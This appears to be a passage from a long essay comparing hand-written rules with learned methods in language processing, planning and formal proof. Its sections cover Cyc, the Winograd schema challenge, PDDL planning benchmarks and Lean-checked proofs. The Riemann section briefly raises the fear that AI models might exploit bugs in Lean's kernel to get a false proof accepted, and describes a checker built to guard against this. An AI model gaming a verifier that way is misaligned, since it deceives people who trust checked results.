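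Rules remain common in some specialised fields. *Development of the user-friendly decision aid Rule-based Evaluation and Support Tool (REST)* (2025) cites a review in which 66 percent of information extraction studies used rules alone. That review must have covered a very different set of papers from the 177 above.

A recent comparison also favours rules. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a program that extracts details such as the faulty component and the kind of failure from factory maintenance orders. On 399 orders, hand-written rules identified the kind of failure correctly 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model was less accurate on every other field too. It often classified real breakdowns as planned work because they were labelled "Preventive". When the builders let it override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from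 the records.

However, the orders were synthetic, and the test used one prompt and one model at a low reasoning setting. Stronger models exist, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do. Combining the two methods in another way raised accuracy on the repair action from 93.0 to 95.0 percent.

### Conditions that favoured rules

Hand-written rules may have won in these cases because their targets were narrow. This explanation fits the maintenance orders, and it fits EngCG in the sense that its target was clearly defined. EngCG's tags avoided vague distinctions of meaning, and a written manual settled doubtful cases, so the linguists knew exactly what their constraints had to achieve. But IBM's parser also had a narrow target, computer manuals with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, and it lost despite ten years of work on its grammar. Expert time therefore doesn't guarantee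 a win either.

Hand-written rules may suit tagging better than parsing because a constraint only has to rule out impossible tags, and EngCG could leave a word undecided. A parser must often choose among hundreds of analyses that are all possible, and experts find it hard to state how much likelier one is than another.

A shortage of labelled text could explain the cases of the Dutch novels and many of the companies. It does not explain EngCG's victory, because the HMM tagger's error had levelled off by the end of its training text, so more text would probably have helped little. It also does not explain the 2011 contest, whose organisers gave everyone labelled texts. In these two cases the rules used information that the learned systems of the time used poorly or not at all, such as distant words in the sentence. That kind of advantage disappears when someone builds a better learner, as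 happened in coreference.

Where labelled text is scarce, a few rules can help train a network. *R2T* (2025) describes a tagger for African languages that learns from untagged text and is penalised when it breaks hand-written rules. For Bambara, a West African language, its builders wrote the rules in about 2.75 hours. The tagger scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for one trained on tagged sentences.

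*RuleChef* (2026) reduces the experts' work in a different way, by having a language model write extraction rules that people can then edit.

Rules also need text that expresses the same thing in only a few ways. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) tried to find the passages in criminal judgments where a court states what happened. Even for this narrow target, the researchers could not list all the words and combinations that judges use, partly because words in the judgments' language take many forms. They added a language model, which cost about a twentieth of a cent per judgment and occasionally invented text. The rules in *Plant Memory* may have the same problem, since the paper predicts lower accuracy on real orders with unfamiliar abbreviations and local expressions.

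## Common sense, inference, planning and proof

After tagging and parsing a sentence, a program's next step is to work out what follows from it. Logic should have an advantage here, because valid deduction never leads from true statements to a false one. But the program must first translate ordinary language into logical statements and supply the facts that human readers take for granted. Logical programs have done far better on planning problems and mathematical theorems, which can come with every object, rule and goal already in a formal language.

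### Turning sentences into logic

In a test of *textual inference*, a program reads a short text and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. Suppose the text is "A captain sold a ship" and the hypothesis is "A captain sold a vessel". A parser analyses both sentences, and another program turns the analyses into logic:

Text: there are an x and a y such that captain(x), ship(y) and sold(x, y)

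Hypothesis: there are an x and a y such that captain(x), vessel(y) and sold(x, y)

A *theorem prover*, a program that searches for deductions, then assumes that the text is true and the hypothesis false, and looks for a contradiction. At first it finds none, because nothing connects ships with vessels. It needs the background rule that for every y, if ship(y), then vessel(y). If c is the captain and s is the ship, the prover can use this rule to infer vessel(s) from ship(s). Captain c therefore sold vessel s, which contradicts the assumption that no captain sold a vessel, so the hypothesis follows.

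The WordNet database contains many links like the one between "ship" and "vessel", but much less of what readers know about events. Suppose a text reports that two sailors drowned when their boat hit a rock, and the hypothesis is that two sailors died in a boating accident. The prover would also need rules stating that hitting a rock is normally an accident and that people who drown as a result died in that accident.

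In 2005 Johan Bos and Katja Markert ran a system of this kind on the 800 test pairs of the first public contest in textual inference. The prover found a proof for only 30 pairs, and 23 of those answers (77 percent) were right. The hypothesis followed from the text in 400 of the pairs, so the prover missed 94 percent of them. A program that answered "no" whenever it lacked a proof would have scored 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

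Bos and Markert attribute the low number of proofs mainly to missing background knowledge, although they had given the prover facts from WordNet, some geography and a few general rules. A prover's deductions are valid, so the seven wrong answers must have come from a bad translation, a bad background rule or a debatable answer key.

To get more answers, they added a program that builds the smallest imaginary situation in which the text is true, and the smallest in which both the text and the hypothesis are true. If the second situation is hardly larger than the first, the hypothesis adds little and probably follows from the text. A learned classifier combined this evidence with a count of shared words. This hybrid scored just over 60 percent.

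Later provers did better on easier material. Abzianidze's *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* describes LangPro, a prover whose formulas resemble ordinary phrases. Its accuracy was close to the best published results on one dataset, and when it found that a conclusion followed, it was almost always right. Its results also exposed doubtful labels in the answer key. But the sentences came mostly from short captions of photographs and videos, which need less outside knowledge than news reports do.

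### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the missing knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) compares Cyc to an expert system (a program built from specialists' rules) that specialises in everyday objects and actions. One of its assertions is "You have to be awake to eat," from which Cyc can deduce that someone who is eating is awake. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

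Lenat thought such facts were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because writers assume that readers know them. This was a good reason to write them by hand in 1984. The later success of language models suggests that text conveys more of this knowledge than Lenat expected. For example, many writers describe someone waking up and then having breakfast, which implies that people eat while awake, even though few writers state it.

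Cyc had about a million assertions in 1995 and more than three million ten years later, after about 900 person-years of work. A history of the project on neonvagabond.xyz puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would start to learn by reading and by running its own experiments, but people wrote most of its general rules by hand.

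It is hard to tell how well Cyc worked. Its builders had a testing system that, among other things, checked whether old questions still got the right answers after someone added new assertions. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, lists a 2009 presentation about a library of some 1,600 "Commonsense Tests". But the builders ran these tests to guide their own work. Outsiders struggled to design a fair test because nobody had specified which questions Cyc should be able to answer. Since people wrote the assertions, nearly all of them are presumably true. It is harder to tell how often Cyc lacked an assertion that a new problem required, and only tests on unseen problems can measure this.

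### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010, the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that anyone could score. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, and the answer changes if "small" replaces "large".

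Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. Judges find that test hard to score, and programs can do well through evasion. A *Winograd schema*, named after an example by Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers to the same question. A trick such as always choosing the nearest noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 percent on average. Levesque also ruled out items that word associations could solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

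Logic-based solvers had the same trouble as Bos and Markert's prover. Arpit Sharma's 2019 reasoning program solved 84.2 percent of 285 items when people prepared the logical statements and background knowledge by hand. With an automatic parser, it solved fewer than half. The 84.2 percent figure overstates the program's ability, because a person who writes the background fact for an item usually knows which answer it has to support. An earlier version scored 69 percent on a selected set of items and no better than chance on a different set.

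The only public contest, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems. The best of the six entries, a neural network, scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on written knowledge, but their builders had included only what the published examples needed. These entries did no better than guessing on new examples.

Language models treat the task as a comparison of probabilities. In a simple version, the program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chooses the sentence to which the model gives the higher probability. No one writes a rule about containers. Kocijan and colleagues list these scores on the standard set of 273 items:

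| System | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules with web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Language model built for the task | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1 percent on 143 of these items. WinoGrande contains about 44,000 similar problems that paid online workers wrote. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, came close to RoBERTa without extra training on pronoun problems.

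Some of the items were flawed. One study found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" goes with roofs much more often than with trees. These items cannot explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57 percent.

WinoGrande had worse problems. A filter meant to remove easy items often deleted only one sentence of a pair, so simple tricks could work again. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56 percent of the remaining questions had no partner. Yanai Elazar and others also objected to lenient scoring and to training sets from which systems learned what the test items required. When they corrected for these problems, the language models they tested scored significantly lower.

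Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the paper's five authors, helped create the challenge. They had assumed that a program would need common-sense reasoning to resolve the pronouns, because they thought people did. They now think this was a mistake and that a high score is weak evidence of common sense in general. In 2022, systems that answered correctly often couldn't identify the right explanation for their answer.

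The objection concerns what the scores mean. It does not favor the logic-based solvers, which took the same kind of test and did worse. It is also somewhat weaker for current models, since the best of them answered nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try.

### Planning from stated rules

In *classical planning*, nobody has to translate a sentence or guess at missing facts. The problem is already in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the permitted actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. Suppose a ship and a crate are in Manila, and the goal is to have the crate in Guam:

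| Action | Required beforehand | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the crate | Ship and crate in the same port | Crate aboard, ship in Manila |
| Sail to Guam | A route from Manila to Guam | Crate aboard, ship in Guam |
| Unload the crate | Crate aboard | Crate and ship in Guam |

A planner searches for such a sequence. It can't examine every possibility in a large problem. With one ship, five ports and ten crates, each crate can be in any port or aboard, which gives 5 × 6^10 states, or about 300 million. Planners therefore estimate which states are closer to the goal. LAMA, a widely used planner, bases its estimate partly on *landmarks*, facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. "Crate aboard" is a landmark, so a state with the crate loaded scores better than one where the ship has sailed away empty. Because the planner applies an action only when its conditions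 hold, any plan it returns will work if the problem is described correctly.

A separate program can check a plan from any source. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads each action, checks its conditions against the current state and confirms that the goal holds at the end.

Early language models failed at small problems. Their usual test set, PlanBench, includes Blocksworld problems, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. These problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

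Researchers also rename the actions and objects to test whether a model follows the stated rules or relies on familiar words. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), "pick-up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "on table" became "planet". The rules stayed the same, so a planner would solve the renamed problem as before. A language model trained on planning problems with the usual names produced no valid plans for the renamed version. Its plans tended to use the original actions, such as picking up and stacking blocks, instead of the renamed ones.

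The newest models do much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. For the second column, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

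| Solver | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

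The best model's lead of 11 problems is small enough to be due to chance. It also depends on two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches and collecting spanners, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, the planner solved 181 problems and the model solved 156. The planner was well ahead at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 31 problems to the model's 16.

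Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with random names doesn't seem to be explained by its recognising the domains. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of them from their structure, including Blocksworld, and it may have remembered methods for those. It never recognised the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, so the original names had apparently helped somewhat.

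Classical planners still need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. There is also no guarantee that a language model's plan will work, or that the model will find a plan if one exists. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but they write that classical planners keep "a decisive advantage" when the task is to find the shortest one.

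### Language models that write for planners

People rarely describe their goals in PDDL, so one practical design has a language model write the formal problem and a planner solve it. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with goals that video-game testers had written in everyday language. All six models they tested translated more than 92 percent of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96 percent. Ambiguous wording caused some of the errors. A planner cannot detect such errors, so it will find a valid plan for the wrong goal.

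Writing a whole problem is harder than writing a goal. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that 49 percent of the problems the model wrote with one earlier design failed a syntax check, because the model couldn't test its own output. With one model, two methods that asked the model directly for a plan did better than every translation method tested except PDDLCoder. Adding a planner helps only if the translation is good enough, as Sharma's solver had already shown for pronouns.

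A language model can also write the planner. In *GenePlan* (2026), models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family wrote programs meant to solve every problem in a domain, and an evolutionary procedure repeatedly improved them. The programs averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (no plan) to 1 (the best plan found by any method). Fast Downward, a classical planner with a 30-minute limit, averaged 0.93. Removing the meaningful names from the problem descriptions made the model much worse at writing working programs.

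### Proposing a proof and checking it

Learning and logic divide the work most clearly in mathematical proof. A learned model proposes the steps, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

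Suppose the model has to prove that if n is even, then n² is even. Since n is even, it equals 2m for some whole number m. To show that n² is even, the model has to name a whole number that gives n² when doubled. If it proposes m², the proof fails, because n² is 4m² and doubling m² gives 2m². If it then proposes 2m², Lean can verify that 2 × 2m² = 4m², which completes the proof. The model can propose any number of bad steps without making the final proof less reliable, because the proof includes only steps that pass the check.

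Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this design well known in July 2024. It solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Their combined score matched that of a silver medallist. AlphaProof trained on a large number of formal statements, and each proof that Lean accepted made the model more likely to propose similar steps. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

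Two years later, models could handle much longer proofs. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People had already found the argument, and the model followed an account published in 1995. The Lean proof was 13 million lines long. When Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores.

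### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but had found a partial result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof followed months of work in which an expert guided the model, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

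No person could have checked a proof of that length in a day, but computers did. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after asking four questions that Buzzard had recently set out:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics |
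| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's own checker and several others accepted the proof |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms that Lean accepts without proof. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems.

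Using several checkers helps guard against bugs in Lean's *kernel*, the small central program that checks every proof. Such a bug could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, and that some people feared a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model attempt this unprompted, but wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The Riemann proof passed this checker too.

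A proof checker does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone could easily write it in Lean for all natural numbers, which there include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and could have no valid proof, but Lean would still compile it.

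A true statement of the wrong theorem is a greater danger, because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily be misled. In a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, also from October, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most important definitions.

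Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a guide to the argument. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A shortened Lean proof of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. The Riemann hypothesis was settled before mathematicians understood why it was true. Logic alone could not have settled it, because the checkers only verified an argument that Alpöge and Claude had found.

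### Proofs about software

Programs, like theorems, have exact formal definitions, so a checker can also verify claims about what they do. Such work used to take a great deal of labor; proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

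Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such tests can find a crash but can't show that no input causes one. The Anthropic team automatically turned the existing tests into formal claims about every input up to a fixed size, and Claude then wrote the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes. It also says that the proof for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proofs.

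Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, because an unsafe program cannot be proved safe. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. Certain inputs could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

These proofs mostly establish that the test programs will not crash with a memory error, so a library could pass and still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the misstated version of Fermat's theorem illustrates the same problem. This problem is easier to avoid when people have already agreed on an exact description of what a program should do. For example, Claude proved that the part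 of the Linux kernel that handles the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

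## Why hand-written systems fell behind

Hand-written systems lost to learned ones in speech, vision and translation, where nobody has agreed definitions of the sound "oo", the look of a cup or a good translation. A proof checker, by contrast, starts from definitions that people have agreed on. Researchers have proposed at least five causes for the losses: decisions made too early, rare cases that rules miss, skills that experts can't put into words, the growth of data and computing power, and the way agencies tested and funded research. Each cause explains some of these losses better than others.

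### Decisions made too early

Many early programs worked as a chain of stages. One stage might turn sound into phones, another phones into words, and others words into phrases and meanings. If each stage passes on only its best answer, a later stage cannot recover an answer that an earlier one discarded. Suppose there are ten stages, each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The share of cases in which the whole chain is right is then

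0.95^10 = 0.60

or 60 percent. The true figure depends on how the errors overlap. If all ten stages fail on the same difficult sentences, the chain is still right 95 percent of the time. If no two ever fail on the same sentence, it is right only half the time.

A program can avoid most of this loss by passing several scored candidates from each stage to the next. If each stage keeps its three best answers, and the right one is among them 99.5 percent of the time, the right answer survives ten stages in about 95 percent of cases. The program can then compare complete answers. It may still choose the wrong one, and it has more work to do, since three options at each of ten stages give 59,049 combinations.

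Erman and colleagues list three conditions for a program of this kind. Some sequence of steps must lead to the correct interpretation, the scoring must rate that interpretation above every other the program generates, and the search must stay within a time or memory limit. Delaying decisions keeps the correct interpretation available but makes the search longer. Learning from data mainly improves the scoring.

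Harpy, the winner of the 1976 tests, is good evidence that search and learning are separate causes. The network described in *The Harpy speech recognition system* had no transition probabilities, and Harpy won partly by keeping many routes open. ANGEL, the rule-based recogniser of the 1980s, is a more direct test of early commitment. Its word matcher improved once its builders added a table of likely labelling mistakes, because a doubtful label then counted less heavily against the right word.

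But some hand-written systems avoided early commitment. Hearsay-II kept rival hypotheses at every level, and EngCG, a tagger written by linguists, could leave a word undecided. IBM's statistical recogniser did commit early, replacing the sound with one of 200 labels every hundredth of a second. Early commitment explains why rigid chains of processing stages did badly, whether their knowledge was written by hand or learned from data.

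### Rare cases and rules that interfere

A few patterns in language are very common, and a huge number are rare. Halevy and colleagues describe much of the data on the web as events that are "individually rare but collectively frequent". Suppose that 1,000 patterns cover 80 percent of sentences and that another 100,000 patterns share the remaining 20 percent equally. A programmer who writes rules for the 1,000 common patterns covers 80 percent of sentences, but rules for the next 1,000 patterns take as long to write and add only 0.2 percentage points.

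New rules also interfere with old ones. For example, a rule that chooses "two" before a plural noun gives the wrong word in "We wrote to sailors". If the programmer adds an exception that chooses "to" after "wrote", the system gets "We wrote two letters" wrong. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and a set of 3,600, the size of EngCG's, contains about 6.5 million, too many for anyone to inspect. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, recalls that attempts to handle unusual links between distant words tended to fix a few odd cases and break more.

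Two experiments isolate this effect, because the researchers changed little except the rules. BBN's extra pronunciations and Stanford's dictionary links, such as the one between "Britain" and "country", described English reasonably well, but they also made wrong answers easier to reach and lowered accuracy.

Statistical training deals with such conflicts by adjusting all the weights together. The program looks for weights that get as many of the training sentences right as possible, and "wrote" may end up as weak evidence for "to" while "letters" becomes strong evidence for "two". A linguist with enough marked text can get part of the same benefit by testing hand-written rules as Brill's tagger tested its own, keeping a rule only if it corrects more tags than it spoils. Large sets of rules can evidently succeed, since EngCG made far fewer errors than the statistical tagger it was compared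 with.

Rare cases also arise in learned systems, but covering each additional one by hand costs more. Halevy and colleagues cite Project Halo, which encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook and reasoned with it very well, at a cost of $10,000 per page. At that rate, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost ten quadrillion dollars.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play draughts like an adult but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over a very long time and left people unaware of how these work, whereas abstract reasoning is recent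 and easier to inspect.

If this is right, rule-writing fails because it requires explanations that experts don't have. Labelling examples requires much less, since a person can mark a face as a friend's without explaining why.

ANGEL's tests fit this account. Its word matcher did far better with phone labels from human spectrogram readers than with ANGEL's own labels, so people could read spectrograms much better than a program built from what they had written down. This does not prove that nobody could have stated the missing knowledge, since more years of work might have narrowed the gap. The parser SPATTER, which learned from examples that people had marked, beat an expert's grammar, and that result also fits the account.

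Cyc had a different problem with the everyday facts it needed. Anyone can state such a fact when asked, but there were too many to write down by hand, and nobody could tell which were missing.

Linguists could also state the rules for tagging well enough for hand-written taggers to beat statistical ones. Perception seems to be hard for some reason besides people's inability to describe it. Learning from examples should have removed that obstacle, but current models still miscount mugs after learning from enormous numbers of pictures. The same models can prove difficult theorems.

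### What more text can do

Microsoft researchers Michele Banko and Eric Brill (creator of the Brill tagger) wanted a better grammar checker. Before trying new learning methods or features, they decided to see how existing methods performed with much more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes their tests of programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the correct answers by hand, because a program can hide a word in any well-edited text and compare its guess with the original.

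They collected a billion words, about a thousand times as many as anyone had used for this task, and tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text. The simplest of their four learners only stored neighbouring words. To fill the gap in "sank ___ ship" with "their" or "there", it checked which had appeared more often between "sank" and "ship". If neither had appeared there, it used only the word before the gap, then only the word after it, and finally picked whichever choice was more common overall.

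Average accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst of five learners did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million. The simple memory-based learner fell from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion. Letting several learners vote raised accuracy when there was little text but lowered it with the largest amount. So the conclusions researchers had drawn from small collections did not hold for large ones.

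The answers in the training data also had to be right. Banko and Brill trained ten versions of one learner on samples from a million words and ran them on new text. Where all ten gave the same answer, they added that case to the training data without having a person check it.

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct answers | 96.24% | 81.83% |
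| The same, plus 10 million words with the program's answers | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| The same, plus 100 million | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| The same, plus 500 million | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion words, correct answers | 98.78% | 90.21% |

Training the program on a thousand times as much text labelled with correct answers cut its errors on "then" and "than" by about two-thirds, and those on "among" and "between" by nearly half. Training it on text labelled with its own answers raised accuracy a little at first, but accuracy then fell again.

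This matters for tasks such as tagging, where people must be paid to label the text. Banko and Brill estimated the cost of tagging a billion words by correcting the output of a tagger that is 95 percent accurate. At 5 seconds to confirm a tag and 15 to correct one, the average is 5.5 seconds per word, which comes to 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour. Project Halo could have encoded 1,500 textbook pages for the same money, though in far more depth than part-of-speech tags provide. People can also label fewer examples if the program selects those it tags with low confidence, and this worked better when there was more text to select from.

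Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that one learning program still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the word that indicated the right answer had not appeared in the training text, so rare cases were still the largest problem. In 42 percent, the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and more text of the same kind would not have helped.

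These experiments show that the amount of text can matter more than the choice of learning method. They tested only programs that learn from data, not a hand-written grammar checker. The results are relevant to rule-based systems only indirectly, because a rule-based program does not improve when someone collects another billion words unless people read them and write more rules.

Halevy and colleagues at Google concluded in 2009 that simple models with a lot of data always beat more elaborate models with less, and they recommended memorisation where the data allow it. The translation systems of the time stored millions of phrases and added general rules only where these improved on the stored phrases, as with dates. Halevy and colleagues also suspected that many tasks have a threshold for how much data is enough. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs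 did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions.

They also offered an explanation for why statistics succeeded first in speech and translation, which are harder than part-of-speech tagging. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, so examples already exist, but they tag parts of speech only when researchers pay them to. This explanation fits translation, where IBM began with parliamentary debates, better than speech, where SPHINX learned from sentences that people had read aloud for DARPA's programme.

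Later developments supported only half of the argument. Language models do learn from unlabelled text, as Halevy and colleagues advised, but they are not simple models. Neural networks now work with abstract representations that have no counterpart in words, which Halevy and colleagues warned are hard to learn and tend to lose information.

### The bitter lesson

In 1980 Erman and colleagues described the move away from general problem-solving methods, which researchers called "weak", as progress. They wrote that powerful programs depend on extensive knowledge of their subject, and gave as examples Dendral, which analysed chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed infections. In 2019 Sutton argued the opposite. He was one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring.

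The argument starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a single research project, a researcher's computing power is more or less fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computing power becomes available. Sutton then makes four historical claims:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
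2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

In a hypothetical case, a system of expert rules has a fixed error rate of 20 percent. A general method starts at 40 percent, but each doubling of computing power removes a tenth of its remaining errors, so after seven doublings its error rate is about 19 percent. If computing power doubles every two years, the general method takes 14 years to overtake the rules, and anyone judging a three-year project would choose the rules.

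Sutton says knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though they need not. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, they become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computing harder to use. Kai-Fu Lee's use of the rule-writers' idle computers to train SPHINX is a good example.

Sutton's examples come from games, speech and vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search and hardly any learning, so it separates the two causes much as Harpy does. Its builders had also written much chess knowledge into it by hand. About 20 years later, programs for the board game Go succeeded by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. The speech example is weaker, because Harpy won the 1970s contest with the least computation of the four finalists.

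Built-in knowledge does not always help at first, since BBN's pronunciation rules and Stanford's dictionary rules did harm straight away. There is better evidence that its benefit levels off. Convolutional networks, which have assumptions about pictures built in, were more accurate than the vision transformer when training photographs were scarce, but lost that advantage when photographs were plentiful. This does not show that the assumptions held the networks back, since the best one was still almost exactly as accurate as the transformer.

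Wider tests of the lesson have mostly supported it. *Bitter lesson*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the essay, cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a large computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. However, papers show what researchers chose to work on, so fashion could have produced the same pattern. The article also cites a study closer to an experiment, which compared ways of improving reinforcement learning. General methods for keeping the training of neural networks stable did significantly better, across many tasks, than improvements designed specially for reinforcement learning. Since people invented both kinds of improvement, this result favours general ideas over specialised ones but does not show that computation beats human thought.

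### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. His essay *A Better Lesson* argues that learned systems still rely on human ingenuity, which now goes into designing the network, choosing how to train it and assembling the training data. Convolution, for example, exists because people know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. A programmer could build that ability in. Brooks argues that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it to the network would be "just as much building knowledge in", and that calling this learning without human help is sleight of hand.

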